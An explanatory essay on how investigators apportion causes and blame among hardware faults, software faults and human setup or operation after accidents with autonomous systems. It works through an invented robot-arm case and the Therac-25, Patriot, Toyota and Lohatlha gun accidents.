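# Attributing blame between hardware, software and operators after autonomous system accidents

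## What an accident investigation has to settle

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out part of its task without a person directing every step. Factory robots, air-defence guns, self-driving cars and AI agents (models that pursue a task by taking actions through tools) are all autonomous to some degree. When such a system hurts someone, the harm often has several causes. A part may have worn out, the software may have done the wrong thing, or someone may have set the machine up badly or run it carelessly. Investigators try to establish how much each cause contributed. Courts, insurers and employers then use the findings for their own purposes.

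The definitions use an invented case. A robot arm stacks crates inside a fence. A switch on the gate should cut the arm's power whenever the gate opens, but a fitter bypassed it during installation and never restored it. A technician walks in to straighten a sensor. At the control panel outside, a supervisor who has not seen the technician restarts the arm, then sees the technician and hits the emergency stop. The arm is moving at one metre per second because the speed limit in its control software is twice what it should be. The brake is worn and has only a quarter of its proper force. The arm does not stop in time and breaks the technician's shoulder.

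The worn brake is a hardware fault, meaning a physical part that breaks, wears out or no longer meets its specification. The speed limit is a software fault, which is an error in code or in its requirements. Code does not wear out, so the limit was already wrong when the robot left the factory, but it did no harm until somebody stood in the way. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, a set of notes on engineering terms, objects to the standard definition of failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required", because a program that does the wrong thing usually never had that ability to lose.

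Setup covers what people do to a system before it runs: installation, configuration, repair, safety stops, permissions and instructions. The bypassed gate switch and the technician's work on the sensor both belong here. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system at the time, in this case the supervisor at the panel. Aviation rules also use "operator" for an airline, but here a company that puts a system to use is called the deploying organisation. A small difference in how a fault arose can change its category. If the fitter had typed the speed limit into a configuration screen, the same wrong number would count as setup, and a different firm would be responsible for it.

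### Four questions

People who ask whose fault an accident was may want to know what happened, what caused it, who is to blame, or who must pay.

Investigators can establish what happened from the record, including when the supervisor pressed restart, how fast the arm moved, where the technician stood and how thick the brake lining was. To determine the cause, they have to compare what happened with something that did not, such as the same morning with a sound brake. To assign blame, they also need a standard of conduct. A fitter who forgot to restore the switch and a fitter whose manager ordered the bypass to save time made the same causal contribution, but few people would blame them equally.

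Liability, the duty to pay, follows from law or contract, and it can fall on a company that did nothing wrong. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, for example, two judges of the UK Supreme Court, Hamblen and Leggatt (2021), held that a claim under an insurance policy depends only on which risks the insurers agreed to cover, and that judgements of fault are not relevant.

### The but-for test and its limits

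Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. This is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English-speaking criminal and tort law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Engineers also use versions of it.

The robot case allows a calculation. The distance an arm needs to stop grows with the square of its speed and shrinks in proportion to braking force (d = v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration). Twice the speed therefore means four times the distance, and so does a quarter of the force. Suppose a sound robot stops in 5 centimetres:

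| | Sound brake | Worn brake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct limit (0.5 m/s) | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Actual limit (1 m/s) | 20 cm | 80 cm |

If the technician stood 50 centimetres from the arm when the brake engaged, both faults pass the test. With either one corrected, the arm would have stopped after 20 centimetres, well short of the technician. Hamblen and Leggatt cite *Wayne Tank*, a case about a real fire with this structure. An employee left untested equipment switched on overnight, the equipment was defective, and the factory burned down. There would have been no fire if the equipment had not been defective, or if the employee had switched it off.

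Too many other causes also pass the but-for test. The technician would not have been hurt without the bypassed switch and the restart, but the same is true of the crooked sensor, the technician's decision to come to work and the company's decision to buy a robot. Hamblen and Leggatt consider this the test's main inadequacy, because it returns "a countless number of false positives". In their example, a ship sinks with its cargo, a loss that depended on bad weather or an unseaworthy hull, but also on somebody's decision to build the ship. The test does not separate negligent acts from blameless ones, so a list of but-for causes cannot settle blame. Lawyers narrow the list by also requiring proximate cause, which has no precise definition but depends, among other things, on whether the harm was foreseeable and the connection direct.

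If the technician had been 10 centimetres from the arm, correcting only the limit or only the brake would not have prevented the collision, because the arm would still have needed 20 centimetres to stop. Neither fault would then be a but-for cause, although a robot with neither fault would have stopped after 5 centimetres and hurt nobody. If one firm wrote the software and another maintained the brake, each could truthfully argue that its lapse made no difference. Judges have long refused to accept that result. In a standard example, two hunters fire at once and each bullet alone would have killed the hiker. The but-for test implies that neither shot caused the death, which Hamblen and Leggatt call "manifestly not consistent with common-sense principles".

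One repair is the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set). It counts a condition as a cause if the condition belongs to some set that was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. Even with a sound brake, the excessive speed, the restart and the technician's position were together enough to produce the harm, but the restart and the position alone were not. The same reasoning applies to the worn brake, so both faults count as causes again. The technician's decision to come to work also counts, so the test still admits too many causes.

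Another repair is to ask about the injury exactly as it occurred. At 10 centimetres the arm strikes at about 0.94 metres per second with both faults present, 0.71 with only the software fault and 0.35 with only the worn brake. Each fault made the blow harder, and the software fault did so more than the worn brake did. This comparison seems useful for measuring contribution, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that if the effect is described finely enough, everything becomes a cause of everything else.

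Even where the test works, its result depends on what the investigator substitutes for the thing removed. Suppose the technician is again at 50 centimetres, and the maintenance manual allows the brake to wear down to a third of its original force. A new brake would have prevented the injury, but a brake at the permitted limit would have needed 60 centimetres to stop the arm, which would still have hit the technician. Whether the actual brake's wear beyond that limit counts as a cause therefore depends on which brake the investigator compares it with. The example also raises a harder question about the responsibility of whoever wrote the manual.

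Engineers can measure a brake, but it is harder to check what a person would have done in other circumstances. The encyclopedia entry uses an American case in which a crewman drowned after falling from a tug that lacked a life preserver. Nobody could show that a shipmate would have thrown one in time, or far enough. It is similarly hard to show whether the supervisor would have looked up if a warning light had been on.

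### Contributing factors, probable causes and root causes

Safety investigators mostly use looser terms, such as "contributing factor". ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the UN civil aviation agency's international standard for aircraft accident investigation, defines this as anything whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or the severity of its consequences. This definition suits prevention better than the but-for test does, because the next technician will not stand in the same spot. At the excessive speed, the worn brake extends the danger zone from 20 centimetres to 80, which is a reason to replace it whether or not it decided the outcome that morning.

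The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calls its main finding the "probable cause" and lists contributing factors after it. In one light-aircraft accident, the NTSB (2024) found that the probable cause was the pilot's improper configuration of an automatic fuel transfer system, which starved the engine. The pilot's failure to monitor the fuel quantity was a contributing factor. After a helicopter broke up in flight, the NTSB listed severely worn threads on a control fitting first, followed by incorrect maintenance procedures.

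Whether a failure is listed as the probable cause or as a contributing factor matters, because readers tend to treat the probable cause as the verdict. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the US National Transportation Safety Board has often reserved "probable cause" for the acts immediately before an accident and listed institutional failures as contributing factors. The board's finding on the door plug that came off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight in January 2024 was more systemic and went beyond the four missing bolts.

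A root cause is the earliest or deepest cause at which an analysis stops, usually one whose removal should prevent a repeat. For example, a brake might wear out because nobody inspected it, and nobody inspected it because the company had cut the maintenance contract. The company had reasons for that too. Ladkin therefore ties the definition to a stopping rule, an explicit, reasoned way to decide how far back to go. Without one, the root cause may just be the point where the investigators ran out of time or reached somebody they did not want to question.

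The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants accident reports to replace the word "causes" with "contributing factors". Its paper *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes", and that calling an error a cause always implies blame. It lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay among the countries whose investigators already avoid the word. Pilots have an obvious interest here, and the paper gives no figures on how people read reports. Still, the Annex's disclaimer about fault is attached to its definition of causes, where few newspaper readers are likely to see it.

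### Who investigates, and what for

Safety boards such as the NTSB investigate accidents to prevent future ones. ICAO makes prevention the "sole objective" of an investigation under Annex 13 and requires states to keep the investigation separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. It defines a safety recommendation as a proposal that in no case has the purpose of creating a presumption of blame or liability. The European wording on aviationreporting.eu's *Safety Recommendations* page is stricter, since a recommendation "shall in no case create" such a presumption. So if a board recommends a new brake design, nobody may infer from this alone that the old design was negligent.

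The practical reason for separating an investigation from the assignment of blame is that investigators depend on what people tell them. ICAO warns that witnesses may stop talking openly if statements and cockpit recordings are used for other purposes. The NTSB also depends on the companies involved. It can invite manufacturers and operators to supply technical staff for the fact-finding, but its rules exclude lawyers, claimants and insurers. The people who know the machine best therefore take part, and they also have a stake in the findings. Governments can have a conflict of interest too, and in March 2026 ICAO adopted guidance for investigations where a state has one, under an amendment that applies from November 2028.

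The separation between accident prevention and liability is incomplete. *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that US law keeps the NTSB's findings of probable cause out of court, but insurers use published safety reports to assess claims, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Annex 13 applies only to crewed aircraft and, from 26 November 2026 under its 2024 edition, certain remotely piloted ones, so it does not cover warehouse robots.

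Other bodies would handle the invented case, each with its own aim. A workplace regulator would ask whether the company broke safety law, and could order changes or seek a penalty. The police would look for evidence of a crime. The robot's manufacturer would want to know whether other robots had the same speed limit, and would prepare to defend itself. A civil court would decide who owes the technician money, based on the evidence the two sides chose to bring. If the machine had been a weapon, the armed forces would probably have convened a board of inquiry, in which a service examines its own equipment and people. After some disasters a government appoints a judge instead, as Britain did after the Piper Alpha oil-rig fire.

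Accident investigations can legitimately serve purposes other than the safety board's. Ladkin notes that some exist mainly to distribute responsibility among manufacturers, companies and individuals, and that lawyers, philosophers and victims' relatives consider this just as important as prevention. But a finding made for one purpose may serve another badly. For example, a board can list the supervisor's restart as a contributing factor because a warning light would be cheap, without asking whether the supervisor did anything wrong.

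Whatever the purpose of an investigation, the methods for getting from evidence to causes fall into two families. Linear methods, such as fault trees, represent an accident as one or more chains or trees of events leading to the harm. An analyst using one would start from the broken shoulder and work backwards through the impact, the restart and the worn brake. In a systems-theoretic analysis, investigators ask why the human and technical controls meant to keep a system safe did not do so. The main example is CAST, which is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP. An analyst using CAST would start from the requirement that the arm must not move while anyone is inside the fence, and ask why the gate switch, the supervisor and the company's own checks all failed to enforce it.

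## How evidence separates a mechanical fault, a software fault and a human act

Both families of methods need evidence, and a broken part, a bad program and a human act leave very different traces. A worn brake is still worn after the accident. The wrong speed limit is also still in the robot's code, but it is one line among thousands and nothing marks it as relevant to the accident. The only traces of the supervisor's decision to press restart may be a log entry and a memory.

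| Suspected cause | Trace it may leave | What can mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A fracture surface, a worn lining, a burnt or shorted contact | Damage from the accident itself, or a real defect that played no part |
| Software fault | A log entry, a saved memory state, or behaviour that recurs under the same conditions | A restart may erase everything, and tests may miss the conditions that matter |
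| Human act, in setup or operation | A switch or control position, a recorded keystroke, testimony | Rescuers move controls, and witnesses forget or have something to lose |

### The order of work

Investigators start by preserving the machine and its records. In the robot case they would photograph the panel, leave the gate switch alone and copy the controller's memory before anyone cut the power. Physical evidence can also be lost. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a patient developed striped burns after treatment on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that staff had thrown away the slotted trays used to block part of the beam before they recognised the burns as abnormal, so they could no longer check whether the slots matched the stripes.

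Next, investigators build a timeline from logs, recordings and witnesses. Separate devices often keep separate clocks, and a two-second difference could reverse the apparent order of the restart and the arm's first movement, shifting suspicion from the supervisor to the controller. Some accidents leave almost no evidence for a timeline. NASA's Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could not identify definitive root causes for its loss, as Johnson points out in *The Detection, Reduction and Mitigation of Failure in Safety-Critical Systems* (2001).

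Inspecting a part can often show when it failed. A crack that grew over months of use leaves a different fracture surface from a single overload, so a metallurgist can usually tell whether a pin broke before the accident or because of it. Wear also takes time, so a collision cannot have thinned a robot's brake lining. But a defective part may have had nothing to do with the accident, and finding one tempts people to stop looking for other causes.

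Investigators can compare a machine with others of the same type, which is why South African investigators inspected the army's other guns after the Lohatlha accident. A worn brake on only one robot suggests a problem with its maintenance, while worn brakes on all of them suggest a problem with the design or the service schedule. Comparing software takes more care, because every machine running the same version contains the same errors. Software that has run for years without trouble on other machines may still contain an error, because the conditions that trigger it may never have occurred there.

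The most convincing evidence of a software fault is usually a failure that investigators can reproduce on demand. They can then vary the conditions one at a time to learn what triggers it. Being unable to reproduce a failure is much weaker evidence against a software fault, because the investigators may not have recreated the right conditions.

Investigators also try to rule out alternatives. The Yakima staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy, and then a heating pad the patient slept with. They X-rayed the pad, and its wires did not match the burns. Elimination only works if investigators consider the true cause. The manufacturer had sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have given an overdose, and the staff eventually recorded "cause unknown".

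In practice, investigators go back and forth between these steps. Johnson warns that a working hypothesis can bias what they collect, so an early guess about the cause may determine which evidence still exists when someone questions that guess.

### Why software is cleared or blamed by default

Leveson and Turner observe that engineers can always attribute a software error to a transient hardware failure. If a software-controlled robot arm moves too fast, a sensor may have misreported its speed, the code may have sent the wrong command, or the motor drive may have malfunctioned briefly. Because all three faults produce the same movement, an engineer who trusts the code can blame the sensor, and nobody can show otherwise without a record of the software's internal state.

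In 1983, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the maker of the Therac-25, drew up a fault tree that left out any remaining software errors and assumed that faulty hardware or random interference caused a computer's mistakes. AECL gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that the most common accident models assume that some component failed. A search for broken parts will miss a fault in code that runs exactly as its author wrote it.

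Investigators can also be too quick to blame software. Johnson notes that they increasingly treat it as a routine cause, as they once treated human error. After software failures led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, for example, investigators focused on software as a possible cause of the Polar Lander's loss too. Any large program contains bugs, so a determined search will find some. David Cummings, an engineer, describes in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) how an expert for the injured party can find bugs and tell the jury that they probably caused the accident, despite having no credible connection between the two.

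Finding no fault, or finding a bug, proves less than it seems to. To blame software with any confidence, investigators need to show that the conditions for the error were present and that the error would have produced the harm that occurred.

### Therac-25: the wrong suspect

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a metal target, and the X-rays then passed through a filter that absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software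 checks instead.

In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was standard practice, and kept doing so until the machine would no longer resume. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

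AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected that one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position had briefly failed, so they wired in that error, found real weaknesses in the design and corrected them. The company then claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". The engineers had shown that a switch failure could have produced the overdose, but not that it did. The Yakima hospital later cited the claimed improvement as a reason its staff had not suspected the machine.

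The software came under suspicion only after two fatal accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The operator pressed proceed, and the beam hit the patient a second time as he was getting up. Two AECL engineers ran tests for a day without reproducing the message. An outside firm ruled out an electric shock, and the centre put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient, and the same thing happened.

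This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered every keystroke. They eventually got Malfunction 54 to appear at will. An AECL engineer who tried the sequence the next day could not reproduce the error until Hager explained that the editing had to be fast.

The reason was a timing error. Once the operator had entered a mode, one part of the program looked up the beam settings and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It was supposed to detect any edits during this time. But it checked for them only while a certain flag was on, and the program cleared that flag after the first of several short delays, so it missed later edits. Meanwhile, a separate task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to match. An operator who changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds got X-ray beam settings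 with the turntable in the electron position. The software did not check that the two matched, and the screen showed the corrected prescription.

The dose display was also wrong, because the chambers that measured radiation had saturated and gave a low reading. An investigator who relied on the machine's figures would have concluded that the patient received too little radiation.

Correcting a typing mistake quickly counts as a cause under the but-for test, since a slower operator would have hurt nobody. But it would be unreasonable to blame the operator, because AECL had provided the editing function to save operators time. AECL's first remedy was still to restrict operators. It sent hospitals a letter asking them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch beneath. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

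The clearest evidence about the Therac-25's missing interlocks came from Frank Borger, a physicist at a teaching centre in Chicago. He had noticed that an older machine, the Therac-20, blew fuses whenever new students started using it. He traced this to unusual editing sequences and found that the Therac-20 had the same bug, but its independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as an accident investigation gets, because the same error killed people only on the machine without the interlocks. Leaving out the hardware was therefore as much a but-for cause of the deaths as the coding mistake was.

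In January 1987 another patient at Yakima received an overdose because of a different bug. AECL checked the hardware for a week before turning to the code. During setup, the program added one to a counter on every pass through a routine, and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. The one-byte counter could only hold values up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had pressed "set" at that moment, with the turntable still in the position used for lining up the patient. AECL fixed the error by setting the variable to a constant instead of adding to it.

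An FDA official thought that the second Yakima error probably explained the Hamilton overdose too, and Leveson and Turner consider software a more likely cause than the microswitch. But they accept that nobody can now determine which error, if any, caused it. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. The final repairs included hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, which would protect patients from bugs that nobody had found. The wider industry has been slow to learn from this. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson observes that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

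### Dhahran: an error that arithmetic could show

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, published its investigation of the failure as *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside a window around that position, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so the computer had to convert the count to seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1.

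In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as one third never ends in decimal. The Patriot's registers held 24 bits. GAO does not print the stored number, but cutting the expansion off after 23 binary places reproduces its figures:

- Stored value: 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 = 0.0999999046
- Loss per tick: 0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
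- Clock error after 100 hours: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A missile travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated these shifts:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last row implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO puts the Scud at 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would give a shift of 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion. Army officials said the Patriot would lose a target once the window had shifted by half. That happened after about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for more than 100. GAO does not explain why the error failed to cancel, although two readings from the same slow clock should share nearly all of it.

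The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided not to use external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The evidence for a software fault comes instead from the code, which GAO's staff examined down to individual machine instructions, and from measurements in Israel. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and two weeks before the attack their data showed a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours. At that rate, the shift at Dhahran would have been 250 per cent. A transient hardware fault would not explain an error that grew steadily with running time on other batteries.

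The software fault is about as well established as such a fault can be, but it does not explain the accident by itself. The original designers expected the Patriot to face aircraft in Europe and to run for only a few hours in one place. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and removed the error by resetting the clock. On 21 February the Army's Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. They had released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the accident.

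### Toyota: two findings and no trace

With the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, wiring and software. Some drivers then reported that their cars had sped up on their own. The possible causes included a sticking pedal, a floor mat that trapped it, a driver pressing the wrong pedal, an electrical fault and a software fault. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to examine the electronics, and NASA published its findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

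NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to the design and source code of Toyota's electronic throttle. They mapped potential hardware and software failures in a branching diagram and examined each in turn. They analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars bought from people who had complained. Electromagnetic interference well above certification levels made some engines slow or stall, but never made one speed up. The number of complaints was a poor guide because it rose with publicity and showed no consistent rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

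The engineers did find one physical trace, a tin whisker (a tiny crystal that conducts electricity) that had formed a short circuit between the two sensors in a faulty pedal assembly. Tests showed that this short circuit could make a car respond jerkily and, in some conditions, weaken one of its fail-safes. But it could have opened the throttle wide without the driver only if a second fault, with a precise resistance, had occurred at the right time. Such faults should normally have left trouble codes in the car's computer, and warranty records showed no sign of a pattern.

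NASA could not check software in the same way. Its engineers described a hypothetical malfunction in which the main processor opened the throttle, kept the engine running normally and left no trouble code. They found no path in the code that would cause this, but noted that there was no way to capture the software's state before an event. The 2005 Camry's crash recorder stored no data from before a crash. NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur".

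The US Department of Transportation quoted NASA's lead engineer as saying that the team had found no evidence of an electronic cause. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less cautious in public: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." IEEE Spectrum reported his remark under the headline *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, which is closer to what NASA concluded.

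Two years later, an Oklahoma jury considered the 2007 crash of a 2005 Camry. The driver, 76-year-old Jean Bookout, had left a freeway, sped down the exit ramp and crashed, and a passenger died. Michael Barr, an embedded-software expert, testified that a software malfunction had caused the crash and that Bookout had not pressed the wrong pedal, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013). Ditlow, of the campaign group the Center for Auto Safety, told a US Senate committee that four engineers from Barr's firm had spent 18 months on the source code, starting from NASA's analysis.

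Barr's theory was that one of the 24 tasks in the engine software, known in court as "Task X", had stopped running. A single flipped bit in memory could stop the task, leaving the throttle where it was. No record from the car showed that this had happened. The plaintiffs also relied on 150 feet of skid marks. According to Koopman (2014), another of their experts, the marks implied that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. The jury awarded $1.5 million in compensation to each victim and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard". The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

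Barr denied that any of this contradicted NASA. In a statement carried by the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he pointed out that NASA had never ruled software out and had only failed to find the specific defects that his team found. This seems right but incomplete. NASA was looking for proof of a fault that could realistically occur across a range of cars, while the jury had to decide whether software was more likely than not to have caused one crash. NASA put reported events at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, so tests on six cars could easily miss a real fault. A very rare fault can still be the best explanation of a particular crash if other evidence makes the alternatives unlikely.

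It is much less clear whether the evidence did so in this case. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Cummings argues that Barr's theory does not withstand technical scrutiny. The driver testified to braking to leave the highway, and Barr placed the start of the acceleration somewhere on the ramp, which was about a thousand feet long. Cummings reasons that the throttle was probably at idle by then, and that if Task X had died at that point, the throttle would have stayed at idle. Once the driver had lifted off the accelerator, the throttle could have stayed open only if the task died within a few milliseconds. Cummings discloses that carmakers have since hired his company, but readers can check the argument without relying on his neutrality.

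The skid marks are good evidence that the driver was braking, which counts against a simple mix-up of the pedals. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that Toyota could not explain them away. But the marks do not show the throttle's position, and even an open throttle could have come from a trapped pedal or an electrical fault. Barr had found defects that might open a throttle. The claim that they caused this crash was an inference, which a log of the software's state could have confirmed or refuted.

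### What recorders must now store

After the Therac-25 accidents, hospitals wanted a printed audit trail to help diagnose faults, and AECL replied that the machine did not have enough memory. To separate the possibilities that Leveson and Turner describe, a recorder has to store what the sensor reported, what the software commanded and what the motor or valve actually did. It also has to record the human's input through a path that bypasses the suspect software. Otherwise, a fault in the pedal electronics could appear in the record as a driver pressing the pedal.

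Current US rules don't guarantee that investigators will have the data they need. When the US government published NASA's findings, it planned to propose requiring event data recorders in all passenger vehicles, according to a statement republished by The Auto Channel (2012). NHTSA later dropped the plan, but it regulates what a recorder must store if a carmaker fits one. A rule it adopted in December 2024 extends the recording period before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 readings a second to 10. Twenty seconds would probably have covered most of the ramp in the Bookout case. However, the rule accepts either the throttle's position or the accelerator pedal's, and an investigator would need both to tell a pressed pedal from a throttle that opened by itself.

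For automated cars, the main question is whether the person or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate recorder that logs when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it detected a severe failure. A Chinese standard that took effect in January 2026 also requires data recorders in cars with automated driving. These logs help investigators distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, but investigators cannot tell from a list of mode changes why the software braked late or failed to detect a pedestrian.

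From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to factory robots in Europe. It requires a log of interventions in the machine's control system and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. For safety systems that change their own behaviour through learning, manufacturers must also enable recording of safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year. In the robot case, the intervention log might show whether anyone had changed the speed limit after delivery. But these records are meant to let manufacturers demonstrate compliance to the authorities, and the regulation does not guarantee the injured technician a copy.

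## Tracing an accident back to a root cause: the Lohatlha gun

A 2007 accident at a South African army range is a good test case for linear methods because a board of inquiry traced it to one small broken part. People who accepted that finding still disagreed about who was at fault.

### What happened on the range

On Friday 12 October 2007, an air-defence battery at the army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape, was about to fire live ammunition for the first time in its training there. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the scene to parliament four days later, in a statement printed in Hansard's *National Assembly* (2007). Eight twin-barrelled Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, each with a crew of four, stood in a row 20 metres apart, facing north towards ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away.

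These guns can find, track and fire at aircraft without human help. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries the crew sets in advance. In manual mode, the crew aims at a target and then clamps the gun so it cannot turn. Lekota said all eight guns were in manual mode that morning.

Soon after the firing began, the gun at the right-hand end of the row had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other crews kept firing, which Lekota called "a very normal drill". When the crew resumed firing, the gun swung left until it pointed along the row, and one barrel fired a burst into the neighbouring crews, killing nine soldiers.

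Accounts of the burst conflict. The next day Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported that the gun had sprayed hundreds of shells through a full circle until its magazines were empty. Lekota told parliament that it fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. The written version of the statement, Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, has the same number of shots "in under a second". Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, has eight shells in two seconds. Hosken and colleagues give the rate of fire as 550 shells a minute, or about nine a second, which allows a rough check:

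| Account | Shots | Stated duration | Time needed at 550 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekota in parliament | 15 to 20 | 0.125 seconds | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Lekota's written statement | 15 to 20 | Under 1 second | 1.6 to 2.2 seconds |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

None of them fits. But 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds and eight shots a little under one, so somebody may have mixed up figures from two versions. The difference matters for judging the crew, because nobody can react in an eighth of a second, but a quick gunner might just have stopped the firing within two seconds.

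The number of injured also varies, from 11 on the first day to 14 in several later reports and 15 in Lekota's statement. Lekota's list of names includes the gunner on the gun that fired, who was receiving treatment for trauma, which may explain the difference between 14 and 15.

### From software to a sheared pin

People first suspected the computer. Hosken and colleagues wrote that an officer had tried to shut the gun down but "the computer gremlin had taken over". ITWeb, a South African technology news site, interviewed Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air-defence guns in the mid-1990s. Young said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. Testers had set up steel poles and a rope to limit its swing, but it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon considered this model unsuitable for fully automatic control,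 and he suspected that yearly budgets had led people to rush testing of the upgrades.

This was a good reason to examine the software, but it concerned trials a decade earlier. The guns were in manual mode, which counted against the software theory because the crews had clamped them and were not relying on the computer's boundaries. The theory still spread abroad. In *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), The Register asked beneath the headline whether a software glitch was to blame, and mentioned further down that the guns were on manual.

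The next explanation came from Jim O'Halloran of the reference work Jane's Land-Based Air Defence, who suggested that the propellant in a jammed shell could have ignited, set off the ammunition in the canisters and sent the turret spinning. It was "not a robot gone out of control", he said, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*. The explanation fitted the stoppage, but in Lekota's account the technicians had finished their repair before the gun moved, and he did not mention an explosion.

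Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that by December a police ballistics report had pointed to a mechanical malfunction, and a preliminary police investigation had found no sign of negligence. On 25 January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of the army's board of inquiry, led by the retired major general Johan Jooste. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that on gun 124 the connection between the hand-motor selector lever and the traverse gearbox had broken. The gearbox turns the gun from side to side. Judging by its name, the lever selects whether a hand crank or a motor drives the gearbox.

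The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. Its technical committee also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about that failure, how to correct it, or what maintenance the guns needed. The board recommended a redesign, new acceptance tests, and inspection and maintenance before the army trained with the guns again.

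According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence. Young disagreed about negligence. In October he had asked whether the guns had end-stops, which are physical barriers that keep a gun within a set arc. He now said his information suggested that they were not in place. End-stops, he said, would have stopped the swing and cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. Engelbrecht does not give the source of Young's information.

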